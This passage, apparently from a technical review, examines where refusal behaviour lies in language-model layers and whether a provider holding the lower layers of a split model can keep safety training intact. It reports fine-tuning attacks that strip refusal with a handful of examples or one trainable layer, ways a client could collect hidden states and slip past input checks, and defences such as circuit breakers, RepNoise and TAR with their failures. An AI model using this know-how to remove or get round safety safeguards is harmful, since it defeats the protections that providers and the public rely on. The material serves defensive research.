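| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6 to 11 | 33% to 67% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 32 | 11 to 15 | 34% to 50% |

One proposal is to freeze a model's safety layers during fine-tuning, so that the new training cannot change them. In tests with training data ranging from ordinary instructions to hidden backdoors, models with frozen safety layers gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and did about as well on the intended task.

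The study gives stronger evidence for the middle layers than a probe would, because scaling their weights changed the models' behaviour and freezing them had a practical benefit. The exact boundaries are less certain, because the researchers located them by counting refusals of harmless questions, which is only a stand-in for refusals of harmful ones. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a seminar presentation on the paper with the same title, Baek also points to the small number of models, the private dataset of 721 items and the lack of tests against strong and varied jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal).

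Other methods give somewhat different locations. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scaled one layer at a time by 10 or 20% and measured the change in refusals. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, around the top of the block in the table, and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Their search began at the 11th layer, on the assumption that earlier layers carry no information about safety, so it could not have found most of the Llama 3 block. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues removed layers from the model and found what they also called safety layers among the early ones. The methods don't all find safety layers in the same place, although most of these results point to the first two thirds of the network.

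### Moving safety-trained weights into a base model

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) reports the most direct test of which weights carry refusal. The experiments used two pairs of models. The first paired the safety-trained RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both of which use the Qwen design and have 28 layers. The second paired a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the base model, each with 32 layers.

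From each of three collections of harmful prompts, they kept up to 30 that the trained model refused and its partner answered. An unchanged partner should therefore refuse almost none of these prompts, and a complete copy of the trained model should refuse almost all of them. They checked every answer by hand. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 for four kinds of hybrid.

| Trained weights in the hybrid | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench |
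|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| Feed-forward weights, all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All weights in the first half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| All weights in the second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

The clearest result is that, in every comparison, hybrids given the feed-forward (MLP) weights of each layer refused at least 2.7 times as often as those given the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 prompts for the Qwen pair, the counts were 61 and 8. The feed-forward hybrid also wrongly refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. This result doesn't help in choosing where to cut the network, because any cut leaves some feed-forward weights on each side.

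To compare depths, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They added trained blocks to the base model one at a time, each time choosing the block that raised refusals most. They ran this search for each combination of two model pairs and three prompt collections, and in all six searches they added layers 8 to 11 first.

The six searches agree only by narrow margins. In four of them, layers 8 to 11 beat the next best block by a single prompt. In the other two, they tied with other blocks, and a secondary count of safe answers that weren't explicit refusals decided the order. One tie was at zero because no single block made the Llama hybrid refuse any SGXSTest prompt. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so a rerun could easily reverse a margin of one. On the 100-prompt set, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to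 23 produced 11. The study gives modest support for a special role for layers 8 to 11, and good evidence that no block of four layers accounts for refusal by itself.

A layer's effect on refusal also depends on which other trained layers are present, so an estimate of how much refusal each layer "contains" can mislead. For the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, a hybrid with six of the seven trained blocks refused 24 of 30 prompts, and adding the seventh lowered the count to 19.

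In the Llama pair, the first half produced nearly all the refusals that either half could produce. In the Qwen pair, the second half produced at least as many as the first, with 44 refusals against 24 on the 100-prompt set. Two pairs are too few to show which pattern is more common, or whether the difference comes from the architecture or from the safety training.

### From recognising content to wording a refusal

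The studies of Gemma-2-9B help explain why no single layer is enough. Khindkar and Povarova examined which features responded most to harmful requests at three of the model's 42 layers. At layer 9, these features mostly represented procedures and subject matter, such as step-by-step guides, DIY and chemical reactions. At layer 31, they represented the language of refusal, including apologies, expressions of regret and safety warnings.

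An AI judge scored answers from 0 to 5 for how far they complied with harmful requests. Switching off 250 features raised the average score by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31, some answers also changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous, while still withholding the instructions. By that depth the features also affected refusals of questions about the model's hidden instructions, which suggests that different kinds of refusal share some of the late steps.

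A plausible reading is that early layers identify what a prompt is about, middle layers turn this into a decision to refuse, and late layers determine the wording. The evidence for this sequence is thin because it comes from one model, three layers and about 20 prompts of each kind. The lack of effect at layer 9 could also mean that later layers recovered the missing information from other features.

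### Forecasts for three cuts

If a 32-layer model is cut at a quarter of its depth, the provider runs layers 0 to 7. These layers can represent the subject of a request, but most of the safety layers in the first table lie above the cut, as do layers 8 to 11 in the transplant study. When Zong and colleagues moved only the first five layers of a trained model, their hybrids refused zero to three of 30 prompts. In such a split, refusal would come almost entirely from the client's layers, which the client can replace.

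With a cut at half depth, the provider would hold the safety layers of all three 32-layer models in the table. The first-half hybrids directly test the case where a client replaces the layers above this cut with the base model's layers. They kept between 7% and 60% of the refusals, depending on the models and prompts. A provider could expect some refusals to survive this swap, but would have little idea in advance how many.

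Cutting a 32-layer model at nine tenths of its depth leaves the client only about the last three layers. In Gemma-2-9B, features for the wording of refusals appeared by about three quarters of the depth, so the provider's layers would probably have done much of the computation for a refusal before the client receives the hidden states. If so, a client that used the base model's final layers would still get refusals in most cases, although none of these studies built that hybrid.

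Moving the cut deeper should increase the number of refusals that an ordinary or careless client sees, but have much less effect on a client that sets out to remove them. Lee and colleagues ended refusal by removing one direction at the final layer, which the client controls at every one of these cuts. The client could estimate that direction from the hidden states the provider sends it. Removing refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer to a harmful request, because lower layers that have prepared a refusal may have computed less of the answer.

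### Why a located behaviour is hard to protect

The proposal to freeze safety layers assumes that an attacker who cannot change the layers where refusal arises cannot remove refusal. Splitting the model between provider and client would enforce the freeze more strictly than any rule about fine-tuning, because the client has no access to the provider's weights. But a refusal must pass through every later layer before it becomes text, and an attacker needs to interrupt it at only one of them.

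In 2023, Hase and co-authors found that the layer where tracing methods locate a fact in a language model is often not the best layer at which to change it. For refusal, Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the depth where they had located it, but an attacker who trained only the layers above still removed the refusal behavior. If refusal is computed in the layers the provider runs, it reaches the client as information in a vector, and the client's program can ignore that information. The provider can make better use of it by reading it with a probe before sending the vector.

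## Experiments in which an attacker can change only the upper layers

By the end of 2023, several groups had shown that a little fine-tuning removes refusal from a chat model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 330 other harmful instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised that share from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%.

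Other groups got similar results on more models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, undid the safety training of eight open models with 100 examples and one hour on a graphics card. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports up to 95% success against GPT-4 with 340 examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices that add a correction to them.

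The training data does not have to look harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught the model a new, obedient identity. Training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3%. Even training on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Unlike these studies, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, by Lee and colleagues, confined the training to the upper layers, as a split would. The experiments used whole models on the researchers' own machines, but they are the closest published test of a client that holds only the final layers.

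### How Lee and colleagues set up the attack

The experiments tested attacks on six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each attack fine-tuned the model briefly on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, all from one public dataset. Each attack was run three times with different random seeds, which changed the training examples, the test prompts and the starting values of the trained matrices. Most runs used LoRA on the attention weights.

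Lee and colleagues compared three attacks. The first could change every layer. The second froze the lower layers, from layer 0 up to about the transition depth, the shallowest layer at which restoring the original model's hidden state brings refusal back. The third, a control, froze the same number of layers at the top of the network and trained the bottom. Freezing any large block leaves fewer weights to train, so they needed this control to tell whether the position of the frozen layers made a difference.

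The study scored the models' answers to AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, in two ways. The first score counts explicit refusals, meaning fluent answers with a phrase such as "I cannot" in the first 400 characters. The second comes from Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that reads the request and the answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. Many of the answers were neither refusals nor unsafe.

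### How patching finds the transition depth

Lee and colleagues ran the original model and the attacked one on the same prompt to find how far up the network the damage reached. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's hidden states at every token position with the original's. The attacked model's remaining layers then produced the next token. They gave that token to both models and repeated the procedure until the answer was complete.

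Write $f_\ell$ for the original model's layers up to layer $\ell$, and $g'_\ell$ for everything above that layer in the attacked model. The patched model computes

$$g'_\ell(f_\ell(x)).$$

If the model refuses, the changes above layer $\ell$ are not enough to end refusal. Lee and colleagues repeated the test at a series of layers and recorded the shallowest layer at which refusal reached half its maximum for that run.

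After an unrestricted attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 examples, patching at layer 12 brought back at most 5% of refusals. Patching at layer 15 brought the rate to 77–91%, and patching at layer 18 brought it to 90–93%, so the transition depth was layer 15. Across the six models, transition depths after 100 examples averaged between 47% and 81% of the network's depth.

Lee and colleagues tested whether inserting foreign vectors is enough by itself to turn a harmful answer into a stock refusal. When they inserted the original model's states from a harmless prompt, refusal never rose above 10%. States from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals at layer 18. The effect therefore depends on what the inserted states encode.

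The same formula describes the patched model and a split model with the provider's original layers below the cut and tampered client layers above it. The patching runs therefore show what would happen if someone tampered with a complete copy of the model and then attached only its upper layers to the provider's untouched lower ones. The combined Llama model would still refuse about nine times in ten if cut after layer 18, but almost never if cut after layer 12.

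That result overstates how much the provider can enforce, because the tampered upper layers had been trained to work with tampered lower layers. A client would instead train its layers on the hidden states the provider sends.

### Training against frozen lower layers

Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers (layers 0 to 17) and trained the rest on 100 examples. The refusal rate fell from 92–96% to about zero. All six models refused between 0 and 4% of requests after attacks restricted to the upper layers.

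The researchers then patched the restricted models to see where the damage had gone:

| Model | Layers in the model | Frozen layers | Transition depth after unrestricted attack | Transition depth after restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0 to 17 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 0 to 15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0 to 16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0 to 20 | 19 | 22–23 |
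| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0 to 31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0 to 39 | 36–40 | 43 |

The shift was largest in Llama, where restoring the original states at layer 18, 21 or 24 brought back almost no refusals, even though the attack had changed weights from layer 18 upward. The other models shifted less, usually to a few layers above the frozen block.

Some of this movement is unavoidable because the attacked and original models are identical below the frozen boundary. Patching there changes nothing, so the transition has to lie higher. But it didn't have to lie ten layers higher, as it did on Llama. In Llama runs with different boundaries, freezing layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, freezing up to layer 11 left it at 15 to 18, and freezing up to layer 23 pushed it to about 29 or 30. As the frozen block grew, the total size of the weight change fell to 55% of the unrestricted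 attack's, while the average change to each matrix the attack could still train rose to 157%.

A test in the other direction gave a consistent result. When Lee and colleagues copied hidden states from the restricted Llama into the original model at layer 28, the original model's refusal rate fell from 93–95% to zero. When they copied states from a model with the same amount of harmless fine-tuning, the rate fell only to 78–85%.

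So the transition depth describes what one attack did when it could train every layer, but not every attack has to reach that depth. If a provider measured its model's transition depth and put the cut just above it, the provider would keep the layers through which the unrestricted attack worked, but a client that trained the remaining layers would still remove refusal.

The attack also worked without LoRA, as full fine-tuning of Llama's upper layers left refusal at 0–1%. Lee and colleagues also tested the earlier proposal to freeze only a middle block of safety layers, using the blocks published with that proposal for four models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%, and freezing an equally wide block elsewhere gave similar results. These tests trained the models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which the proposal's original tests did not. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning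 via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a similar finding, that freezing individual neurons identified as critical for safety does not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

### Four, two or one trainable layers

A cut at half depth still lets the client train half of the model's layers. Lee and colleagues also ran the attack with only the last four layers, the last two or the last one trainable, again with 100 examples. Before the attack, every model in this table refused at least 92% of requests. Each range covers three seeds.

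| Model | Refusals: four layers | Refusals: two | Refusals: one | Unsafe answers: four layers | Unsafe answers: two | Unsafe answers: one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0–3% | 70–75% | 63–71% | 45–62% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–1% | 1–4% | 0–4% | 3–28% | 8–20% | 51–61% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10–16% | 33–50% | 66–73% | 4–12% | 10–17% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 57–69% | 71–78% | 90–96% | 1–3% | 0–1% | 0% |
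| Qwen2.5-14B | 1–3% | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–2% | 0–3% | 0–3% |

Yi-1.5-9B also stopped refusing with four trainable layers. With two, it refused 1–6% of requests and gave unsafe answers to 39–64%. With one, it refused 6–11% and gave unsafe answers to 29–59%.

On four of the six models, an attacker who could train one layer out of 32 or 48 removed nearly all explicit refusals. Of the other two, OLMo-2-7B kept a third to a half of its refusals when the attack could train two layers, and OLMo-2-13B kept most of its refusals even when the attack could train four. The control runs suggest that this resistance depended on the position of the trainable layers. When the attack could train only the bottom two layers of OLMo-2-13B, refusals fell to 1–3%, compared with 71–78% for the top two.

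Lee and colleagues do not explain why the OLMo models differ. The models' refusals may depend more on computation in the lower layers, which would help a provider because the attacker cannot change those layers. Or 100 examples may be too few to retrain the upper layers of these models, in which case an attacker could succeed by spending slightly more on training.

### Losing refusal and producing harmful content

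The columns for unsafe answers matter more to a provider than those for refusals, because a client gains as little from a useless paragraph as from a refusal.

The two scores agree on Llama but not on Qwen. With four trainable layers, Llama stopped refusing and 70–75% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 93–98% under an unrestricted attack. Qwen refused 1–3% of requests and gave unsafe answers to 0–2%, so at least 95% of its answers were neither refusals nor unsafe.

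Lee and colleagues pooled 1,800 answers from the restricted attacks on all six models and found 535, or 30%, that contained no refusal phrase but that Llama-Guard classified as safe. The unrestricted attacks gave only 131 such answers. Almost all of the 535 were fluent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. In one example from the half-depth freezes, the restricted Llama was asked for a program to steal a company's data. Its answer no longer opened with a familiar refusal, but it repeated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical".

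Someone who looked only at refusal rates would therefore overestimate the attack, and in other cases could miss harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o-mini that still refused often after ordinary fine-tuning but sometimes produced threats and sexual insults when they answered.

The results for Tulu count against a simple explanation of the low unsafe rates, in which the lower layers impose a limit by preparing a refusal instead of an answer. Tulu gave unsafe answers to 51–61% of requests with one trainable layer, but only 3–28% with four. An attacker who can train four layers could leave three of them unchanged, and so can do anything that an attacker with one layer can. The lower figure therefore can't be a ceiling set by the frozen layers. It is what one training recipe achieved with 100 examples, and a client could try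 other recipes.

Qwen and OLMo-2-13B provide no such counterexample, since their unsafe rates stayed at or below 3% however many of the top four layers the attack could train. A real limit remains possible for those models. An attack with more than 100 examples could test this, but Lee and colleagues did not run one.

Any such limit is much smaller at half depth, at least on Llama. Full fine-tuning of only the layers above layer 17 produced unsafe answers to 67–85% of requests, compared with 96–98% when every layer was trainable. The restricted model also fitted its training examples about as closely as the unrestricted one.

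Llama-Guard classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and it can classify a confident but wrong recipe as unsafe. So none of these figures measures how often the attacked models gave instructions that would work.

### What the provider gains by holding the lower layers

Lee and colleagues also tested the attack on the bottom four layers instead of the top four, and it did more damage. Refusal rates fell to between 0 and 32% across the six models, and 50–95% of answers were unsafe. On Qwen, attacking the bottom four layers made 60–74% of answers unsafe, compared with 0–2% for the top four. On OLMo-2-13B, the figures were 78–94% and 1–3%.

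This comparison favors splits in which the provider keeps the lower layers. In a U-shaped split, and in the common design where the client holds only the first few layers, the client controls the layers from which this attack was most harmful. The benefit of withholding them was large on Qwen and OLMo-2-13B but modest on Llama, where the unsafe rate was 90–94% for attacks from the bottom and 70–75% for attacks from the top.

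Freezing the lower layers also protects against small amounts of harmful data. On Llama, the unrestricted attack cut the refusal rate to 0–5% with only five harmful examples. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the rate was 91–96% after an attack with the same examples. The protection still held at ten examples but had failed by 25. On OLMo-2-7B, it held at 25 examples, with a refusal rate of 95–98%.

The effect was weaker in other models. With 25 examples, Tulu kept 21–52% of its refusals and Qwen kept 33–60%. With ten examples, Yi kept 85–93%, but freezing the top layers instead gave 80–87%, so the position of the frozen block made little difference. Lee and colleagues could not assess OLMo-2-13B because even the unrestricted attack failed with so few examples.

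A customer with mostly legitimate data is a more realistic case. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, five of them harmful. Without the freeze, refusals fell to 0–10%, and 78–94% of answers to harmful requests were unsafe. With the freeze, refusals stayed at 74–92% and unsafe answers at 8–16%, and the model still learned its intended task almost as well. With 15 harmful examples, refusals fell to 8–14% even with the freeze.

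A split model would provide this protection automatically, since an honest customer can train only its own layers. If a few harmful examples slip into the customer's data, the trained model will probably keep refusing. The protection does nothing against a hostile customer, who can choose the proportion of harmful examples.

### Harmful requests remain recognisable after an attack

Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them, unchanged, to the attacked ones. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well. When the test on Llama used separate prompts for training and testing, the probes scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 82–94% of the time. A classifier that used only the words of each prompt did so 81% of the time.

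Some of the surviving signal therefore comes from vocabulary alone. Probes on base models do almost as well, so most of the signal was there before safety training, and its survival is weak evidence that any of that training is still intact.

The attacks also shifted the scores. A harmful prompt still tended to score higher than a harmless one, but a threshold chosen on the original model no longer separated them well. In the Llama test, average accuracy with the old threshold was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Resetting the threshold using harmless prompts raised accuracy to 71%.

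Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, found a similar shift after training on harmless data, and traced it to the end of the chat template, the fixed tokens that follow the user's request and hand the turn to the model. They applied probes from eight original models to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. In the versions that had become less likely to refuse, the original model's threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template, and at most 3% at the end of the request.

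The near-perfect scores may partly reflect the choice of datasets. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and one other collection, and their harmless ones from Alpaca and another. Lee and colleagues found that word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca 99.2% of the time. However, Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between the two token positions with requests of matched length and with requests from new sources, although their probes were weaker on the new sources from the start.

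All of these shifts in probe scores followed changes to layers that the probe's input depended on. In a split model, the client cannot change the provider's layers, so the same text gives the same hidden states at the cut, and the same probe score, whatever the client does to its own layers.

### From the experiment to a real client

Fine-tuning a layer requires its inputs and a way to trace errors in the output back to its weights. The client layers' inputs are the hidden states that cross the cut, and the client can stop tracing errors at the cut because nothing below it needs to change. A client can therefore carry out the restricted attack without seeing any of the provider's weights.

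The client would need little data. If 100 training examples averaged 300 tokens each, it would need 30,000 hidden states, or about 250 megabytes for a model like Llama-3.1-8B. It would have to request them only once, since the provider's layers always give the same output for the same input. A limit of 50,000 hidden states a day would not stop the client from collecting them.

The provider would, however, see the training text. To get the hidden states for an example, the client has to send both the request and the answer as tokens, so a client using Lee and colleagues' data would submit a hundred harmful requests with their harmful answers, which an input check might well flag. It is less clear whether the check would stop a client who chose other data, because Qi and colleagues removed refusals with ten examples that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. However, Qi and colleagues trained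 every layer, and Lee and colleagues did not test such data with the lower layers frozen.

A real client could also do things that the experiment left out, such as using thousands of examples, training towards a different objective, or replacing $g$ with a larger network. It could also train the output projection, which Lee and colleagues kept fixed even in the runs with full fine-tuning. The attack's successes therefore carry over to a split better than its failures do. If 100 examples and one trainable layer can end refusal on Llama, a client with more resources can do so as well. OLMo-2-13B resisted the same attack, but it might not resist a stronger one.

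The provider of a split model can't use repairs that edit the attacked weights, because those weights are on the client's machine. Lee and colleagues tested one such repair, which a company that hosts its customers' fine-tuned models could use. They found that removing the two strongest components of the weight change often repaired an attacked model. After short attacks on the attention weights of four models, this brought refusals back to 76–100%. Longer training made the repair less effective, and an attacker who spread the change across many components defeated it completely.

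The evidence is narrow in other ways. The six models have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small for commercial systems, and none had tamper-resistant training. All the harmful examples came from one dataset, and every attack trained the model to predict the next token of a harmful answer. Only Llama was tested with the full series of frozen boundaries. The estimates of transition depth also leave out 18 runs in which the model kept more than 20% of its refusals, so they describe only attacks that worked. These gaps leave much doubt about where a larger model's transition depth would lie, or how many harmful answers a client could get from its last few layers. The evidence about refusal at a half-depth cut is stronger, because the restricted attack succeeded there on every model that Lee and colleagues tested.

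## Experiments on safeguards trained into the weights

Lee and colleagues attacked models that had ordinary safety training, which was not designed to withstand tampering. Other researchers have tried to train safeguards that an attacker cannot remove even with full access to the weights. Most of them wanted to protect openly published models, where the attacker can change every layer. In a split model, the client can change only the upper layers, but it can discard any safeguard there, so a method is useful to the provider only if it works from the layers below the cut.

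Circuit breakers and representation noising would corrupt the hidden state at the cut when the text is harmful. TAR and SEAM are designed to make harmful training fail. Filtering the pretraining data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, so the hidden state would contain none. A provider that withholds the hidden state needs a gate instead of special training.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their internal computation breaks down when they begin to produce harmful text. The training uses a set of harmful texts $x_s$ and a set of ordinary texts $x_r$. Write $h$ for the original model's hidden state and $h'$ for the new one. The loss is

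$$c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2.$$

The first term reaches zero when the new state for a harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The second term keeps the states for ordinary text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

For Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues computed this loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20 of the 32. The training took 20 minutes on one graphics card. They tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and combined with nine kinds of attack. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama, while scores on general tests fell by less than 1%.

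Two of the nine attacks resemble things a client could do. In one, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, which a client can do by choosing the tokens it feeds back to the model. This attack's success rate on Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. In the other, the attacker changes hidden states in the middle of the network to suppress refusal. Its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

This safeguard could sit entirely below a cut after layer 20, about two thirds of the way up the model. An earlier cut may also be possible. Zou and colleagues trained only layers 14 to 16 of a model that also reads images, and computed the loss at layer 16. Under attack with specially altered images, the model's compliance fell from 91% to 14%.

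The first term of the loss is weak protection for a split provider, because a vector at right angles to the original can contain all the same information. Suppose a model paired up the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state and replaced each pair $(a, b)$ with $(-b, a)$. The new vector would always be at right angles to the old one, since $a(-b) + ba = 0$, and the first term would be zero. A client could reverse the change exactly. Training may not produce such a simple change, and Zou and colleagues saw the length of the vectors change sharply as well as their direction. But the loss does not require the model to destroy information, so only an attempt to train new layers on the altered states could show whether the information was gone.

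None of the nine attacks changed the model's weights. Later in 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues fine-tuned the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B in five ways and then tried jailbreaks on it (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). The jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same fine-tuning. So circuit breakers did not make the model harder to retrain, even though they made it much harder to trick with prompts.

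### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the information that a model uses to write harmful answers. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them, which would explain why a little fine-tuning brings them back. Their method, RepNoise, uses a loss with three parts:

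$$\mathcal L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term is the usual training loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the same loss on harmful answers, but with a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The noise term measures how far the hidden states for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, and training reduces that distance layer by layer.

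Rosati and colleagues describe the aim of RepNoise as reducing the mutual information between a harmful text and its hidden states. Given the injectivity theorem, this training cannot reduce that information to zero, but it can make the states harder to use.

In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful questions and answers, then had a classifier score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). An attack with 10,000 examples raised the unprotected model's score from 0.05 to 0.74. The model protected with RepNoise scored 0.12 after the attack. RepNoise hardly changed the model's results on general tests.

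They also repeated the defence training with some layers frozen, to find out which layers the training had to change. The attacker could still change all 32 layers afterwards. The table gives harmfulness scores after three attacks.

| Layers frozen during defence training | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 1,000 examples, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
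| No defence training | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the row for layers 20 to 31, the whole defence was in layers 0 to 19, which a provider could keep below the cut. The result is favourable for a provider because the defence held against an attacker with more access than a client would have. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from this experiment that removing harmful information has to begin in the lower layers.

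One result not shown in the table complicates the pattern. When Rosati and colleagues froze only the last layer, the 10,000-example attack raised the score to 0.67, but when they froze the last twelve layers, the score was 0.13. Depth doesn't explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that RepNoise is sensitive to its training settings, and either figure might change if the experiment were repeated.

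Rosati and colleagues could defeat the defence with higher learning rates and more data, and it also failed when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the defender's. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model after fine-tuning, about the same as for the unprotected model, although the two had different base models. The frozen-layer experiment therefore shows that the defence can be placed below a cut, but not that it would stop a determined client.

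### TAR

The defence that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights. An inner attacker starts from $\theta_0 = \theta$ and fine-tunes on harmful data for $K$ steps, up to 64. In its simplest form, each step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k), \qquad A(\theta) = \theta_K.$$

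The outer defender then adjusts the original weights to make the attacked model as safe as possible while preserving its ordinary abilities:

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb E_{A}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ is high if the attack has worked, and the average is over a collection of simulated attacks. The retain loss combines the usual training loss on ordinary text with the squared distance between the new hidden states and the old ones. Working out exactly how a change in $\theta$ would affect the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so the defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the unattacked ones.

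The choice of tamper-resistance loss $\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Maximising entropy worked better, because it makes the attacked model spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

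The main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, to measure knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge, and random guessing would get about 25% of them right. The attacks on protected versions of Llama-3-8B used up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | WMDP: no defence | WMDP: TAR, before attack | WMDP: TAR, after attacks | General knowledge: no defence | General knowledge: TAR |
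|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy on restricted knowledge close to the level of guessing, but it lowered accuracy on general knowledge by about 11 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded about 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model was also worse at conversation.

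A provider could not use the published version of TAR unchanged below a cut, because its training changes the whole network. Before the rehearsed attacks begin, the method maps the hidden states for dangerous text to random vectors in every layer. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested this first step without the rest of TAR, attacks that could retrain the whole model largely undid it, raising biology scores from 27.3% to 61.6%. Any method that only scrambles the hidden states may have the same weakness.

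TAR's protection also depends on which attacks the defender includes in training. Attackers who fine-tuned an early version first on harmless text and then on biology brought its accuracy back up to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to the training, that figure fell to 29.7%. With 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, twice the usual length, results varied with the order of the attacker's data.

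### SEAM and the self-destructing model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make a successful attack worthless. Their method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that training on harmful data damages the model's general ability. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data. One step of harmful training changes the loss on harmless data to approximately

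$$\ell_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx \ell_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b.$$

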